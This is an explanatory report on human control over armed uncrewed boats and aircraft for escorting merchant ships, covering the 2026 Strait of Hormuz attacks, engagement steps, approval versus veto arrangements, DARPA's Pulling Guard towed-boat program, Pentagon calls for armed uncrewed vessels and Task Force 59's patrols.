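# Human control over armed uncrewed vessels and aircraft used for maritime escort and patrol

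## What is an uncrewed escort, and what does human control mean?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard. A person steers it remotely, software steers it, or the two share the work. Navies want USVs and uncrewed aircraft for escort and patrol. Escort means staying with a ship or group of ships to protect it during a voyage. Patrol means watching an area of sea and responding to whatever turns up there. Proposed escorts range from small armed boats to a towed craft from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If a craft is armed, someone has to settle who or what decides to fire its weapons. The remote supervisor is the person, ashore or on another ship, who oversees the craft and has authority over its weapons.

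Uncrewed boats are best known for one-way attack, in which a boat full of explosives runs into its target and destroys itself. The people who launch an attack boat usually know what they want to hit, but an escort moves among fishing boats, dhows and other merchant traffic, most of it harmless, and has to pick out the rare threat. Many uncrewed boats carry sensors but no weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes one of these, the Australian Bluebottle, which crosses the ocean on surveillance voyages and is taken over remotely by a person when it has to avoid a collision. Human control of a boat like that is a matter of seamanship, and harder questions arise when the boat is armed.

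### What merchant ships need protection from

Piracy is the oldest of the threats and now one of the smaller ones. The International Maritime Bureau counted 51 incidents of piracy and armed robbery worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 116 a year earlier, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). Somali pirates still hijacked eight ships in those nine months of 2026.

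About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Since then, at least 150 merchant ships have come under attack in the region and 26 people have died, according to News' *150 ships targeted, 26 killed in attacks in, around Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The worst month was October, when at least 37 ships were attacked.

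The weapons include anti-ship missiles, aerial drones, swarms of fast boats, uncrewed boats full of explosives, and limpet mines, which an attacker fixes to a hull, according to Lloyd's List's *Naval escorts would cap tanker transits at under 10% of normal volumes*, from March 2026. Sea mines disrupt overall traffic the most, because a single confirmed mine can stop every ship. Attackers already use uncrewed craft. Mint's *Can Trump really defend all tankers in the Persian Gulf?* reports that a remote-controlled boat hit an oil tanker early in the war and killed an Indian sailor. On 29 November US forces destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat before it could lay mines, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*.

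A warship escort protects a tanker by staying close enough to act. Its radar searches the air and the surface, and its crew sort what they find into traffic, unknowns and threats. They call an unknown boat on the radio, put their own ship between it and the tanker, and may fire a warning shot before they fire to hit. They skip most of these steps against a missile, which can't be hailed or warned off. *Kevin Rowlands reacts to the prospect of escorting convoys of tankers* describes modern convoying as layered protection, with ships and sensors spread out and sharing information, partly because a large visible formation makes a large target. This has replaced the older arrangement of tankers in a neat line with warships ahead and astern.

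### Too few destroyers

Security experts consulted by Lloyd's List estimated that a basic escort through the Strait of Hormuz would require eight to ten destroyers for each convoy of five to ten merchant ships. At best, they thought, this would get just under a tenth of the usual 45 to 50 tankers through each day. Mike Plunket, a naval analyst at Janes, gave a lower ratio of two or three escorts for four or five tankers, which is still about one warship for every two tankers.

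No navy has that many to spare. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) estimates that the US has 74 guided-missile destroyers. The Congressional Budget Office's *Maintenance Delays for Conventional Navy Ships* (2025) projects that the main class of destroyer will spend an average of nine years, more than a quarter of its planned life, out of the fleet for maintenance. If a quarter of the 74 are in maintenance at any given time, about 55 remain for everything the US Navy does worldwide, including training. One convoy on the larger estimate would use about a sixth of those. James Holmes of the US Naval War College says in the Mint article that most destroyers in the Gulf have to guard the aircraft carriers, which leaves "just a handful of ships" for convoys.

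In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, as many as 30 US Navy ships took part in escorting tankers. The Navy then had 38 cruisers, 69 destroyers and 107 frigates, the smaller ships that did much of the escort work. Today it has 7 cruisers, 75 destroyers and no frigates. Hans Tino Hansen, who runs the Danish firm Risk Intelligence, gives these figures in Verkkouutiset's *Saattueet eivät ratkaise Hormuzinsalmen kriisiä*. The number of escort-capable ships has therefore fallen from 214 to 82. European navies also have too few escorts, on a smaller scale. The European Union's Red Sea mission, Aspides, could organise at most four escorted transits a day when shipping companies needed eight to ten, according to CIMSEC's *With the Shield, or On It?*, and many companies sent their ships around Africa instead of waiting.

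On 4 May 2026 the United States began escorting stranded ships out of the Gulf with destroyers, more than 100 aircraft and 15,000 service members, according to Lin's *Maritime risks remain high in Strait of Hormuz despite US Navy escorts* (2026). President Trump soon abandoned the plan. Bloomberg's *U.S. Looks to Unblock Hormuz With Quiet Version of Project Freedom* (2026) reports that by June the military was protecting ships by less public means. In mid-November the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues threat advisories to shipping, counted about 28 US-assisted transits a day, according to Gulf News' *Burning LPG tanker, missing crew, armed skiffs* (2026). Before the crisis the daily total was about 85. The quieter arrangement moves many more ships than the experts expected of close convoys, but tankers keep getting hit, with 17 struck between early November and the end of the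 month.

The case for uncrewed escorts rests mostly on numbers, but more vessels might not be enough by themselves. Jackson (2026), in *The Price of Doubt*, points out that American warships had intercepted nearly everything Iran fired at them, yet the strait was still closed three months into the war. Shipowners stay away when even a few attacks get through. Cheap armed boats would accompany ships that now sail without an escort, but they help only if they stop enough attacks to change shipowners' minds, and they must be able to shoot to do that.

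### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a chosen target. Firing comes late in a longer sequence, which a US Navy teaching text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists calls "detect to engage". According to the text, every weapon system goes through the same functions, from detecting a target to selecting a weapon. The number of steps varies by source. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* lists 28 functions and considers what AI could do for each. This report uses nine steps.

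On 17 November 2026, a skiff carrying weapons and ladders approached a cargo vessel in the Gulf of Aden, about 50 nautical miles from the Yemeni coast. The ship's armed guards fired a warning shot and the skiff returned to its mothership, Gulf News reported. In a hypothetical version of this encounter, the merchant ship is a tanker with no guards, and an armed USV is keeping station beside it. A small boat appears four nautical miles away, travelling at 25 knots, and will reach the tanker in just under ten minutes.

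| Step | What happens with the small boat | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar or a camera picks up something on the water | All of it |
| Track | Its course and speed put it on a line to the tanker | All of it |
| Classify | It is an open boat with an outboard engine, not a buoy or a dhow | Much of it, from images and radar returns |
| Identify | It belongs to fishermen, a coastguard, pirates or an enemy force | Some: software can look for a broadcast identity, but many small boats broadcast none |
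| Judge intent | It is about to attack, or it is cutting across to reach its nets | Software can flag speed, heading or a ladder; these are signs and not proof |
| Warn | The USV sends a radio call, a siren, a light, perhaps a warning shot | The sending; making sense of the response is harder |
| Authorise | Someone with authority decides to use the weapon | Technically all of it; whether it should is the dispute |
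| Fire | The gun aims and shoots | All of it |
| Assess | The boat stops, turns or keeps coming, and there may be people in the water | Some of it |

Legally and morally, the two most important of these steps are positive identification and the assessment of hostile intent. Positive identification is reasonable certainty that the detected object is a lawful target. Hostile intent is judged from behaviour that suggests a vessel or aircraft is about to attack. Computers are good at detection and tracking, which are largely matters of physics and geometry. Judging intent is a different sort of problem, since a fisherman racing to save his nets from a tanker's propeller can look much like an attacker until quite late.

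The table also shows that autonomy is better judged for each function than for a whole vessel. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates at least four functions in a weapon system, each of which can have its own degree of autonomy: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, but a person has picked the target. A Samsung sentry gun discussed in the paper finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. Similarly, a USV could cross an ocean without help and still carry a gun that only a person can fire. A craft that navigates, detects and tracks by itself, while a person selects the targets it attacks, is usually called semi-autonomous. When a navy or a manufacturer calls a vessel autonomous, it may mean only that the vessel steers itself.

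### Approval, veto and autonomous engagement

There are three main arrangements for the authorising step. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", the craft cannot fire until a person authorises that engagement. Under human veto, or "human on the loop", the craft can fire on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Under autonomous engagement, the system selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Some automatic guns that defend warships against missiles can already work this way.

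Approval and veto may look identical on the supervisor's screen on a calm day, but they lead to different outcomes when the supervisor does nothing. This could happen if the small boat is one mile off and the supervisor is busy with another craft, or the radio link has dropped. A gun that needs approval will not fire, so the tanker will be hit if the boat is full of explosives. Under a veto arrangement the gun will fire, even if the boat is full of fishermen, and they will die. Choosing an arrangement therefore partly means deciding which of these mistakes to risk when the supervisor does not respond.

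Official definitions sometimes differ on which weapons count as autonomous. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, which Devitt quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. It expressly includes systems that an operator can override. An armed boat that attacks unless its operator vetoes the strike is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition, even though the operator watches it the whole time.

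The boundary of what counts as approval is also unclear. A supervisor might authorise fire on one particular boat, on "the three fast contacts to the north", or on anything that comes within half a mile of the tanker in the next twenty minutes. Somewhere between the first example and the last, the supervisor goes from approving a particular engagement to setting a rule for when to fire.

### Control in advance and control at the moment of firing

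Rules of that kind are themselves a form of control. Days before the voyage, people can limit where a craft may use its weapon, for how long, and against what type of target. An escort's gun might work only within a mile of the tanker, only until the tanker clears the strait, and only against uncrewed boats. Firlej and Taeihagh call one version of this control-by-design, which also covers how the weapon is built and tested. They contrast it with direct control, where an operator gives input or overrides the machine during use. A sea mine is an extreme case of control set in advance, since human choice about its victims more or less ends when the crew lays it.

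Devitt makes the fullest argument for deciding early. She argues that people can't speed up careful reasoning on demand, so if events at sea move too fast for it, they have to do it beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what doctors should do once the patient can no longer decide. Similarly, a commander would work with a weapon system in simulations and trials, then set out in advance what it should do, and would be accountable for the result. Devitt leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough for this to work, and she proposes a method without saying what the limits should be.

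The weakness of setting rules in advance is that the person who wrote them has not seen the particular boat they are applied to. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as A News explained in a report on the United Nations weapons talks. Tight limits reduce that uncertainty, and "uncrewed boats only" is a much safer rule than "fast boats", provided the sensors can tell whether anyone is aboard. A craft can have both kinds of control at once, with narrow limits set beforehand and a person who approves each shot within them.

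The United States has argued at the UN talks against treating that last approval as the main safeguard. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, its delegation described an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends. The delegation said such an operator controls every shot but exercises little if any judgment. This argument suits US policy, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control", but it is sound anyway. If the supervisor of the tanker's escort has eight seconds to respond to a red box marked HOSTILE and no camera picture to check it against, the approval does little more than delay the shot and record who authorized it.

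The argument shows that having a button to press does not ensure that a supervisor exercises judgment, but not that removing the button would put judgment anywhere else. A supervisor with a clear picture of the situation, a few minutes and real freedom to refuse is in a very different position from the one with eight seconds. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a supervisor is acting by reflex. One who has approved every recommendation for a year may be pressing without looking, or the recommendations may have been right.

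Inattention is a problem as well as speed. Devitt notes that people lose concentration when very little happens, which is the case for most of a patrol. She gives the Bluebottle as an example of one remedy. The system filters out the uneventful hours and calls a person when it detects a change or something ambiguous. On an armed escort, that call might come after six hours of empty water, when the small boat is already less than four miles away.

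## What has been proposed to guard merchant ships?

The most detailed American plan for protecting merchant ships with uncrewed craft is a DARPA program called Pulling Guard. A merchant ship would tow a small, armed, uncrewed boat. A drone attached to the boat by a cable would carry cameras, and a remote supervisor would decide whether to fire. The Pentagon has also asked companies for several other kinds of armed uncrewed surface vessels, mostly to protect warships or hunt small craft, though some could probably escort merchant ships.

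### The boat, the box and the drone

In DARPA's August 2026 podcast episode *The Sea Changer*, Christopher Kent, the naval architect who manages the Pulling Guard program, described a towed boat with a box of computers and weapons on its deck and a drone overhead. The merchant ship would leave port unarmed, pick up the boat at sea and release it before arrival, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s ‘Pulling Guard’ Program Could Solve the Strait of Hormuz Crisis*. During the tow, the drone's cameras would search the water in visible light and infrared, and software would find and track vessels. Raytheon (2026), which is building one version of the sensing system, plans to send the tracks to remote operators in real time so that they can decide whether to engage.

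The drone lifts the cameras so they can see farther. From three metres above the water, the horizon is about 3.6 nautical miles away, and a boat at 25 knots covers that distance in under nine minutes. From an assumed 50 metres, the horizon is nearly 15 nautical miles away, which gives about 35 minutes. Those times start when a boat could first come into view, and a supervisor won't be able to tell what it is until it is much closer. A cable can also carry electricity up to the drone. DARPA wants the watch to last for days, and a small drone can't fly that long on batteries.

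DARPA prefers sensors that emit little or no signal, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry for uncrewed ship-defense autonomy and weapons* (2025). An attacker then can't find the escort by detecting its radar signal. This is probably a small advantage in most cases, since the escort follows a tanker that anyone can see and that normally broadcasts its own position.

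Towing at speed is itself an engineering problem. Kent says that nobody tows anything at 16 miles an hour (about 14 knots), roughly the speed of a large bulk carrier, and container ships travel at about 24 knots. Two of the program's five teams work only on the boat and the towing.

The other three teams work on what Kent calls the sensing and sense-making, which he considers the harder part. Their software has to scan the horizon and identify who is nearby and who could be a threat. This covers some of the identification and intent steps of an engagement. The supervisor would still decide whether to fire, but would base that decision on the software's classifications. If the software marks a fishing boat as a threat, the supervisor starts from that label and has to find a reason to doubt it.

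Heimdall, another of Kent's programs, keeps a gunner's camera centred on a moving object but does not identify the object. A person chooses what to follow, works out what it is and makes every firing decision. Pulling Guard gives more of the early steps to software because there is no lookout or gunner aboard to do them.

### Why not put the weapons on the ship?

Arming the merchant ship itself would be mechanically simpler than putting the weapons on a separate craft, but Kent objects to it, mostly because of insurance and port access. Governments bear their own losses when a warship is damaged, but a merchant ship depends on commercial insurers, who don't want to cover the consequences of military action. Military vessels also need different clearances to enter port. Kent argues that if the weapons are on a separate craft, the military that runs it is responsible for the shooting and the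 merchant ship remains an ordinary merchant ship.

That depends on insurers, port authorities and courts accepting the separation. Annati (2025), in *USA launches PULLING GUARD*, suspects that a craft on a towline would legally count as part of the ship that tows it, which would bring back the problem DARPA is trying to avoid. An enemy may also see little difference between a ship that carries missiles and one that tows them.

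Towing also has a practical advantage, because a small boat under tow doesn't need enough fuel to cross an ocean or enough power to keep up with the merchant ship. *Suitable Warfighting Adaptive Payloads (SWAP-USV)*, a July 2026 call from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) for armed boats that sail by themselves, set minimums of 10 knots and a range of 200 nautical miles. A bulk carrier would outrun a boat that only met the minimum speed. A faster boat with the same range would have to turn back or refuel after about 14 hours beside the carrier.

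Saronic, one of the companies in Pulling Guard, advertises a better boat, the 24-foot Corsair, with a top speed above 35 knots and a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles, according to Army Recognition's *Pentagon Pulling Guard Selects Raytheon to Shield U.S. Sealift*. The boat presumably has to travel below its top speed to reach that range. The range is still enough for a strait or a gulf, and a boat like Corsair would need a tow only on longer voyages.

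The drawback of a towline is that it keeps the weapons behind the ship. A free-sailing boat can go out to meet an unknown vessel, look at it closely and get in its way, as a warship would. Army Recognition expects Pulling Guard to put itself between the attacker and the ship, but this would be hard without releasing the line, particularly if the attack came from ahead of a 300-metre tanker. Annati thinks the craft will probably have its own engine, which would help. If it stays on the line, it will have to use the drone to look more closely and radio, lights or a siren to give a warning.

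Annati also asks who would repair the craft, since neither the contractor nor the Navy would have a technician there. A merchant crew could perhaps untangle a line or restart a computer, but it is hard to imagine them servicing a missile launcher.

### Protection as a service

DARPA plans to serve shipping companies and the Navy with the same craft, under what it calls "protection as a service". Kent says that shipping companies need protection from pirates and terrorists and want lower insurance rates, while the Navy needs to protect its own supply ships and the wider merchant fleet in a war. A company would own the craft and Navy personnel would operate it. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the company would provide the craft under contract to the ship being escorted, so shipping companies would pay, at least in peacetime. In wartime the craft would be available for military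 escorts.

GovSignals' *Pulling Guard* reports that DARPA hopes two companies will eventually offer the service. DARPA's plans for fiscal 2026 included work on how to bring the craft to market, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). Naval Today's *DARPA picks Saronic for semi-autonomous vessel protection program* (2026) reports that Saronic is working on how the service could continue after DARPA's funding ends. The price will matter a great deal, because shipowners can compare it with the cost of armed guards, higher insurance or a longer route.

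The Debrief gives a slightly different account, in which private companies operate and maintain the craft while the military provides oversight and decides on lethal force. Under that arrangement, a contractor's employees could watch the screens for six hours and a sailor could join them only when there was a decision to fire. The sailor would have legal authority but would have missed everything that led up to the decision. DARPA's own phrase, "contractor-owned, government-operated", is probably a better guide to the plan, and it means Navy personnel would be at the controls throughout.

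The number of people the Navy would need is less clear. Kent describes one or two sailors supervising a single craft, instead of the 500 he counts aboard a cruiser or destroyer. DARPA's program page describes one person supervising several craft, which would be much harder if two came under attack at once.

Even Kent's ratio would greatly reduce the number of sailors needed. About 85 ships a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the 2026 crisis. If each towed a craft around the clock and supervisors worked eight-hour watches, the Navy would need 255 to 510 sailors to stand watch each day. By Kent's count, the higher figure is about the crew of one warship. These figures exclude spare staff, commanders and the people who handle the weapons in port, but the total would still be small compared with the crews of a destroyer fleet.

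Kent also says that Pulling Guard would protect ships almost as well as a warship, for "pennies on the dollar". This may be true against pirates and explosive boats, but it can't be true against everything that has hit ships in the Gulf, because DARPA is designing Pulling Guard mainly to counter uncrewed surface vessels and other small surface threats. A towed boat with cameras and short-range rockets can't clear mines and has little chance of shooting down anti-ship missiles, which a destroyer can do. Pulling Guard would deal with part of the problem that keeps shipowners away, but warships would still have to deal with the missiles.

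### Who would decide to fire?

DARPA states that a remote supervisor will keep authority over engagement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' summary of the solicitation describes the supervisor as "in the loop", which normally means that a human must approve engagements.

However, "authority" is a looser word than "approval" and could also cover a single order to fire on a whole group of boats. The Debrief reports that DARPA wants the system to defeat coordinated attacks with high probability. During such an attack, a supervisor would be tempted to approve targets in batches. The published descriptions fit best with approval of each engagement, but they don't rule out approval in batches.

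The merchant ship's captain, or master, would also be in the decision-making loop, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Seeks Unmanned Escort Platform for Commercial Ships*. Army Recognition's *How Does US Plan to Replace Destroyers with Drones* explains that remote military operators would still hold the authority to engage. The master could help by recognizing a harmless boat that looks threatening on a screen ashore, such as one bringing a pilot the master had called. But the master would also be aboard the ship under threat, and may want to shoot sooner than a supervisor in an office would. It remains unclear whether the master could stop a shot or only advise.

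### What DARPA has said about weapons

The government would supply existing munitions for the craft, including guided rockets and short-range missiles, according to The Debrief. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists 2.75-inch "fire-and-forget" rockets with an infrared seeker. In August 2026 Kent said every weapon the teams were then looking at was a missile or something like one.

The trade press has suggested a much longer list:

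- Annati thinks the likeliest candidates are two light missiles, the Longbow Hellfire and the Griffin.
- New Atlas' *Towed defense platform protects cargo ships from drone attacks* says DARPA has not specified the weapons, and suggests electronic warfare, directed energy or missiles.
- Army Recognition adds remotely operated guns, small interceptors, and dazzlers, which are bright lights or lasers that overwhelm eyes and cameras.

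These are guesses, and Kent's remark counts against the guns and lasers, at least for now. Hellfire and Griffin are still possible.

The choice of weapon affects how much control a supervisor has. A fire-and-forget rocket steers itself after launch, so the supervisor can reconsider only before firing it. With a laser-guided missile, someone has to keep the laser on the target, and can sometimes swing the laser away at the last moment if the target turns out to be a fishing boat.

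Missiles are also poorly suited to warning people. One warning shot turned back the skiff in the Gulf of Aden, and a craft that carries only missiles has no cheap way to do the same. A gun or a dazzler would give the supervisor an option between a radio call and a lethal shot, which is a good reason to add one even if it does little against an explosive boat.

### Five teams and a date in 2029

DARPA published the solicitation on 1 May 2025 and set a deadline of 25 July for full proposals (*Pulling Guard*, 2025). It made the awards that December, but the companies announced them only in February 2026. Defense Daily's *DARPA Selects RTX, Charles River, Leidos And Saronic For Pulling Guard* names Raytheon, Charles River Analytics, Leidos and Saronic as winners. Kent counts five teams, which suggests at least one more winner.

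Raytheon is handling the sensing for DARPA with its tethered drone, cameras, detection software and command system. Saronic is designing the modular boat, according to MarineLink's *Saronic Tapped for Pivotal DARPA Autonomous Vessel Program* (2026). Because different companies are building the boat and its equipment, they have to agree early on how the parts connect. That agreement means DARPA can later replace a sensor or a weapon without designing a new boat.

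The first phase lasts 18 months. Saronic's agreement, worth up to $11.97 million, runs from 9 December 2025 to 9 June 2027, according to HigherGov's *HR0011269E015* (2025), so about two-thirds of that time has passed. Raytheon says the phase will consist of simulated engagements that test the equipment and how operators work with it. Simulations are a sensible way to find out whether a supervisor can follow five fast boats on a screen, but they are less likely to show how the same person performs after several uneventful nights.

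The second phase lasts 21 months and covers integration, manufacturing and the move to commercial service. HigherGov's *Pulling Guard Industry Day* shows that DARPA planned from the start to have fewer companies in this phase. Raytheon expects to add real launchers and weapons then, so the craft is unlikely to fire anything live before the second half of 2027. DARPA wants two complete, working demonstrators by the end of the 39-month program, in about March 2029. The Debrief also expects no commercial service before early 2029, which is too late for the present crisis in the Gulf.

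Kent thinks the technology should work but said "policy issues" might stop it. The engineering may well be easier than the policy, since DARPA is mostly adapting existing sensors and weapons. Someone still has to persuade insurers, ports, foreign governments and the Navy to accept a privately owned boat that fires the Navy's missiles. Kent is due to leave DARPA by the end of 2026, about a third of the way through the program.

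### Boats that sail alongside

The more obvious design is a boat that sails beside the ship under its own power. The US Navy tried this in February 2022, when a security squadron and a Coast Guard cutter took a small uncrewed boat through a simulated escort in the Chesapeake Bay (Martinez, 2022, *Navy Tests New, Force Multiplying Technology*). In *Awarion® AI maritime technology enhances naval escort safety in crowded harbor environments*, Charles River Analytics, now part of Pulling Guard, describes its work on automating the boats that escort aircraft carriers through crowded harbours.

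A harbour is an easier place to start because the distances are short, a crewed boat can be close by, and the escort doesn't need to carry fuel for a week. Both projects mainly concern driving the boat and noticing threats. If the Navy armed such a boat, an officer on the escorted warship would be the natural person to authorise fire, because that officer can see the same water. A merchant ship usually has nobody aboard with that authority, so Pulling Guard needs a supervisor somewhere else.

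### The Pentagon's 2026 calls for armed boats

In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, asked for uncrewed surface vessels that can each carry and launch at least two aerial drones. Together they must be able to strike with at least two kilograms of payload and check the damage afterwards. DIU wants a mix of reusable drones and one-way attack drones. It is offering up to $100 million in prizes, in three rounds over a year, and has budgeted a further $200 million for later development and production. It wanted the winners of the first round ready for use within 120 days.

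DIU's call is more for patrol than for escort. It wants boats that search a defined area and intercept what they find. It would also like, but doesn't require, boats that can shadow a vessel by themselves, and a boat that can do this could presumably also keep station beside a tanker. The targets include explosive USVs, small drones and smuggling boats, the last of which Peck (2026), in *Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones*, calls an interesting inclusion. Destroying an explosive USV is an easy decision once somebody has identified it, because nobody is aboard. The decision is harder for a smuggling boat, which has a crew and is usually no danger to the ships around it.

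DIU says that drones should strike "under operator command". Operators must be able to fly the drones and steer the boat through live video from beyond the horizon, and must keep "positive control" throughout. This could be a strong form of human control, because a person who steers a drone by camera watches the target until impact and can turn the drone away if there are fishermen aboard. But this control needs a good video link for the whole flight, and DIU plans to test the boats under active jamming. DIU doesn't specify whether a drone that loses its video may finish the attack.

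DIU's scoring favours entries that cover more sea with fewer people, and one of its measures is how much manual supervision a system needs. Companies therefore have an incentive to reduce supervision, though DIU's requirement for positive control limits how far they can reduce it.

On 19 October 2026 DIU opened the second round, for boats armed against aircraft and drones. Johnston (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 120-Day "Sprint" to Field Counter-UAS Armed USVs*, reports that DIU wants production-ready boats in service within 120 days, or by mid-February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The boats would carry guided rockets or existing missiles such as Hellfire, Stinger and the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile (JAGM), and would have to hit drones and helicopters more than three nautical miles away. Most of the hardware already exists. The American company Saildrone fired a JAGM from one of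 its boats at a naval exercise off Hawaii this year, and the French firm Exail is supplying a USV to the US Navy's research office as a testbed for a counter-drone system.

DIU says the boats are meant to defend the surface fleet, and Johnston's account doesn't mention merchant ships. The boats would still be useful to merchant ships, because aerial drones are one of the threats that Pulling Guard mostly leaves to others.

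Weapons on these boats would stay "under human supervision", in Johnston's words. That could mean a person must approve every shot, or can only veto shots. The targets make relying on a veto more tempting here than in Pulling Guard. A propeller-driven attack drone at 100 knots covers three nautical miles in under two minutes, and DIU expects the boats to work where communications are poor. A mistake would also usually do less harm, because most drones have nobody aboard, but helicopters are an exception. Any arrangement that gives the boats enough freedom to stop a swarm of drones would need a reliable way to leave the decision to fire on helicopters to a person.

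DIU has been much more explicit about mines. DIU (2026) announced a $10 million contest in May for clearing them from a safe distance, partly to protect commercial shipping. The requirements say that the craft must send back enough information for positive identification, and that a person at an operations centre must then authorise the mine's destruction. This is the clearest requirement for human approval in the contests, but it is also where approval is easiest to give. A mine doesn't move and has nobody in it, so there is plenty of time to ask and a mistake does relatively little harm.

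### Larger boats with larger missiles

The Navy also wants much bigger armed USVs, called Modular Attack Surface Craft. Its notice, in GovernmentContracts.us' *Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC)*, calls for vessels that the Navy can adapt to different threats. Defense-Aerospace's *Solicitation Calls for Scalable USVs Ready for Mass Production in 18 Months* describes boats that can hold 25 knots in moderately rough seas, with launchers in standard shipping containers. The launchers could fire the Tomahawk, a cruise missile used mainly against targets on land, or the SM-6, a long-range missile that can shoot down aircraft and other missiles.

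A boat with SM-6 missiles could help defend a convoy against the anti-ship missiles that Pulling Guard can't stop, and it would be fast enough to keep up with nearly any merchant ship. But it is unlikely to carry a destroyer's radar, so another ship or an aircraft would probably have to find the target and pass on its position. The Navy would save on launchers and crews, but it would still need an expensive radar nearby.

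Defense-Aerospace compares the command arrangements to those of small warships, which suggests that Navy officers would authorise fire through the usual chain of command. One shore station would manage several boats while keeping radio transmissions to a minimum, so that an enemy can't locate them. Limiting transmissions is harder if a human must approve fire, because each approval requires the boat and the station to communicate.

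| Proposal | Main job | Weapons | Who would authorise fire | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling Guard | Escort of merchant and supply ships | Guided rockets or short-range missiles | Remote Navy supervisor, with some role for the ship's master | Service from early 2029 |
| DIU call, July 2026 | Patrol against small craft and drones | Small attack drones | Remote operator, by live video | First boats within 120 days |
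| DIU call, October 2026 | Defence of the fleet against drones and aircraft | Hellfire, JAGM, Stinger, guided rockets | A human supervisor; approval or veto not specified | Tests in early 2027 |
| Modular Attack Surface Craft | Extra missile launchers for the fleet | SM-6, Tomahawk | Presumably Navy officers, through a shore station | Mass production within 18 months is the aim |

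## What have uncrewed craft done on patrol and escort so far?

Uncrewed boats have watched shipping in the Gulf for the US Navy for several years. In the 2026 war with Iran they have also patrolled, rescued two airmen and attacked a naval base. There is no public record of an uncrewed boat firing a weapon to protect merchant ships. Where the military has said who fired to protect them, it was mostly the crews of warships and helicopters.

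### Task Force 59 and its sail drones

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 as its first unit for uncrewed systems and artificial intelligence (gCaptain, 2026). The Navy had too few crewed ships to watch the region's waters constantly (ABC News, *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members*, 2026). The task force sent out boats with sensors, used AI to look for patterns of behaviour in their recordings, and passed the results to commanders and warships, mainly to detect smuggling and hostile Iranian activity. The boats and software therefore handled the early steps of an engagement, and a crewed ship had to carry out any later steps.

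The task force began testing one of its first boats, the Saildrone Explorer, in the Gulf in 2022. The Explorer is unarmed, wind-powered and about 25 feet long. Iran soon tried to seize some of these craft. On the night of 29 August 2022, the US Navy saw a support ship from the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) towing an Explorer away. A nearby US patrol ship responded at once, and the Navy sent a helicopter from Bahrain, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

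The Iranian ship dropped the towline and left about four hours later. According to Crisis Group, the IRGC said that the drone had lost its navigation link and that the ship towed it to prevent an accident. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that a few days later an Iranian frigate hauled two more Explorers out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day.

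The Explorer had no way to stop anyone from tying a rope to it. It depended on a crewed ship close enough to help, and this dependence limits how many warships such boats can free for other work. Task Force 59 has since tried arming a boat. In a 2024 exercise, its Devil Ray, a fast craft used mainly for surveillance, fired live munitions at a training target.

### Patrol, rescue and attack in the war with Iran

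On 26 March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it was using uncrewed speedboats on patrol against Iran. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had never before acknowledged using such vessels in an active conflict. The boats, called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), are about five metres long and come from the Maryland company BlackSea. They had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on these patrols.

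That isn't much patrolling. One boat at sea around the clock for the first 26 days of the war would have logged more than 600 hours, so on average less than one GARC was out at any moment. The average speed was about five knots. A GARC can do 22 knots and a bulk carrier does about 14, so the boats probably spent most of their time loitering and can't have spent much of it keeping up with merchant ships.

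Captain Tim Hawkins, spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the GARC helps the fleet know what is happening in the area. He didn't say whether the boats on patrol carried weapons. A GARC can carry explosives and ram a target, but Jeans found no indication that the United States had yet used uncrewed vessels in an attack. One GARC had recently broken down during a failed test in the region.

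An operator can steer a GARC by hand, have it follow a target by radar, or control several as a swarm, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel* (2026). Following a radar contact is much of the navigation that an escort needs. Sarah Weinstein, who commands one of the Navy's USV units, said in June that her unit had turned the GARC into a boat that can do escort as well as surveillance. But the patrols in the Gulf don't show that it has escorted a tanker.

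Task Force 59 began using a second type of boat, Saronic's Corsair, in late March. At about 3 a.m. on 9 June, an American Apache helicopter on patrol came down in the sea off Oman. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. A Corsair found the two crew members. They climbed aboard, and it took them to another spot on the water where a helicopter could winch them up. The rescue took about two hours. Hawkins said the military picked the boat because it was close by and could do the job, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026).

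The rescue is a good sign for some parts of escort work. An uncrewed boat reached the airmen in the dark and came close enough for them to climb aboard, and an escort would need similar handling to inspect an unknown vessel up close. But the airmen wanted to be found, and nobody had to judge whether they were dangerous.

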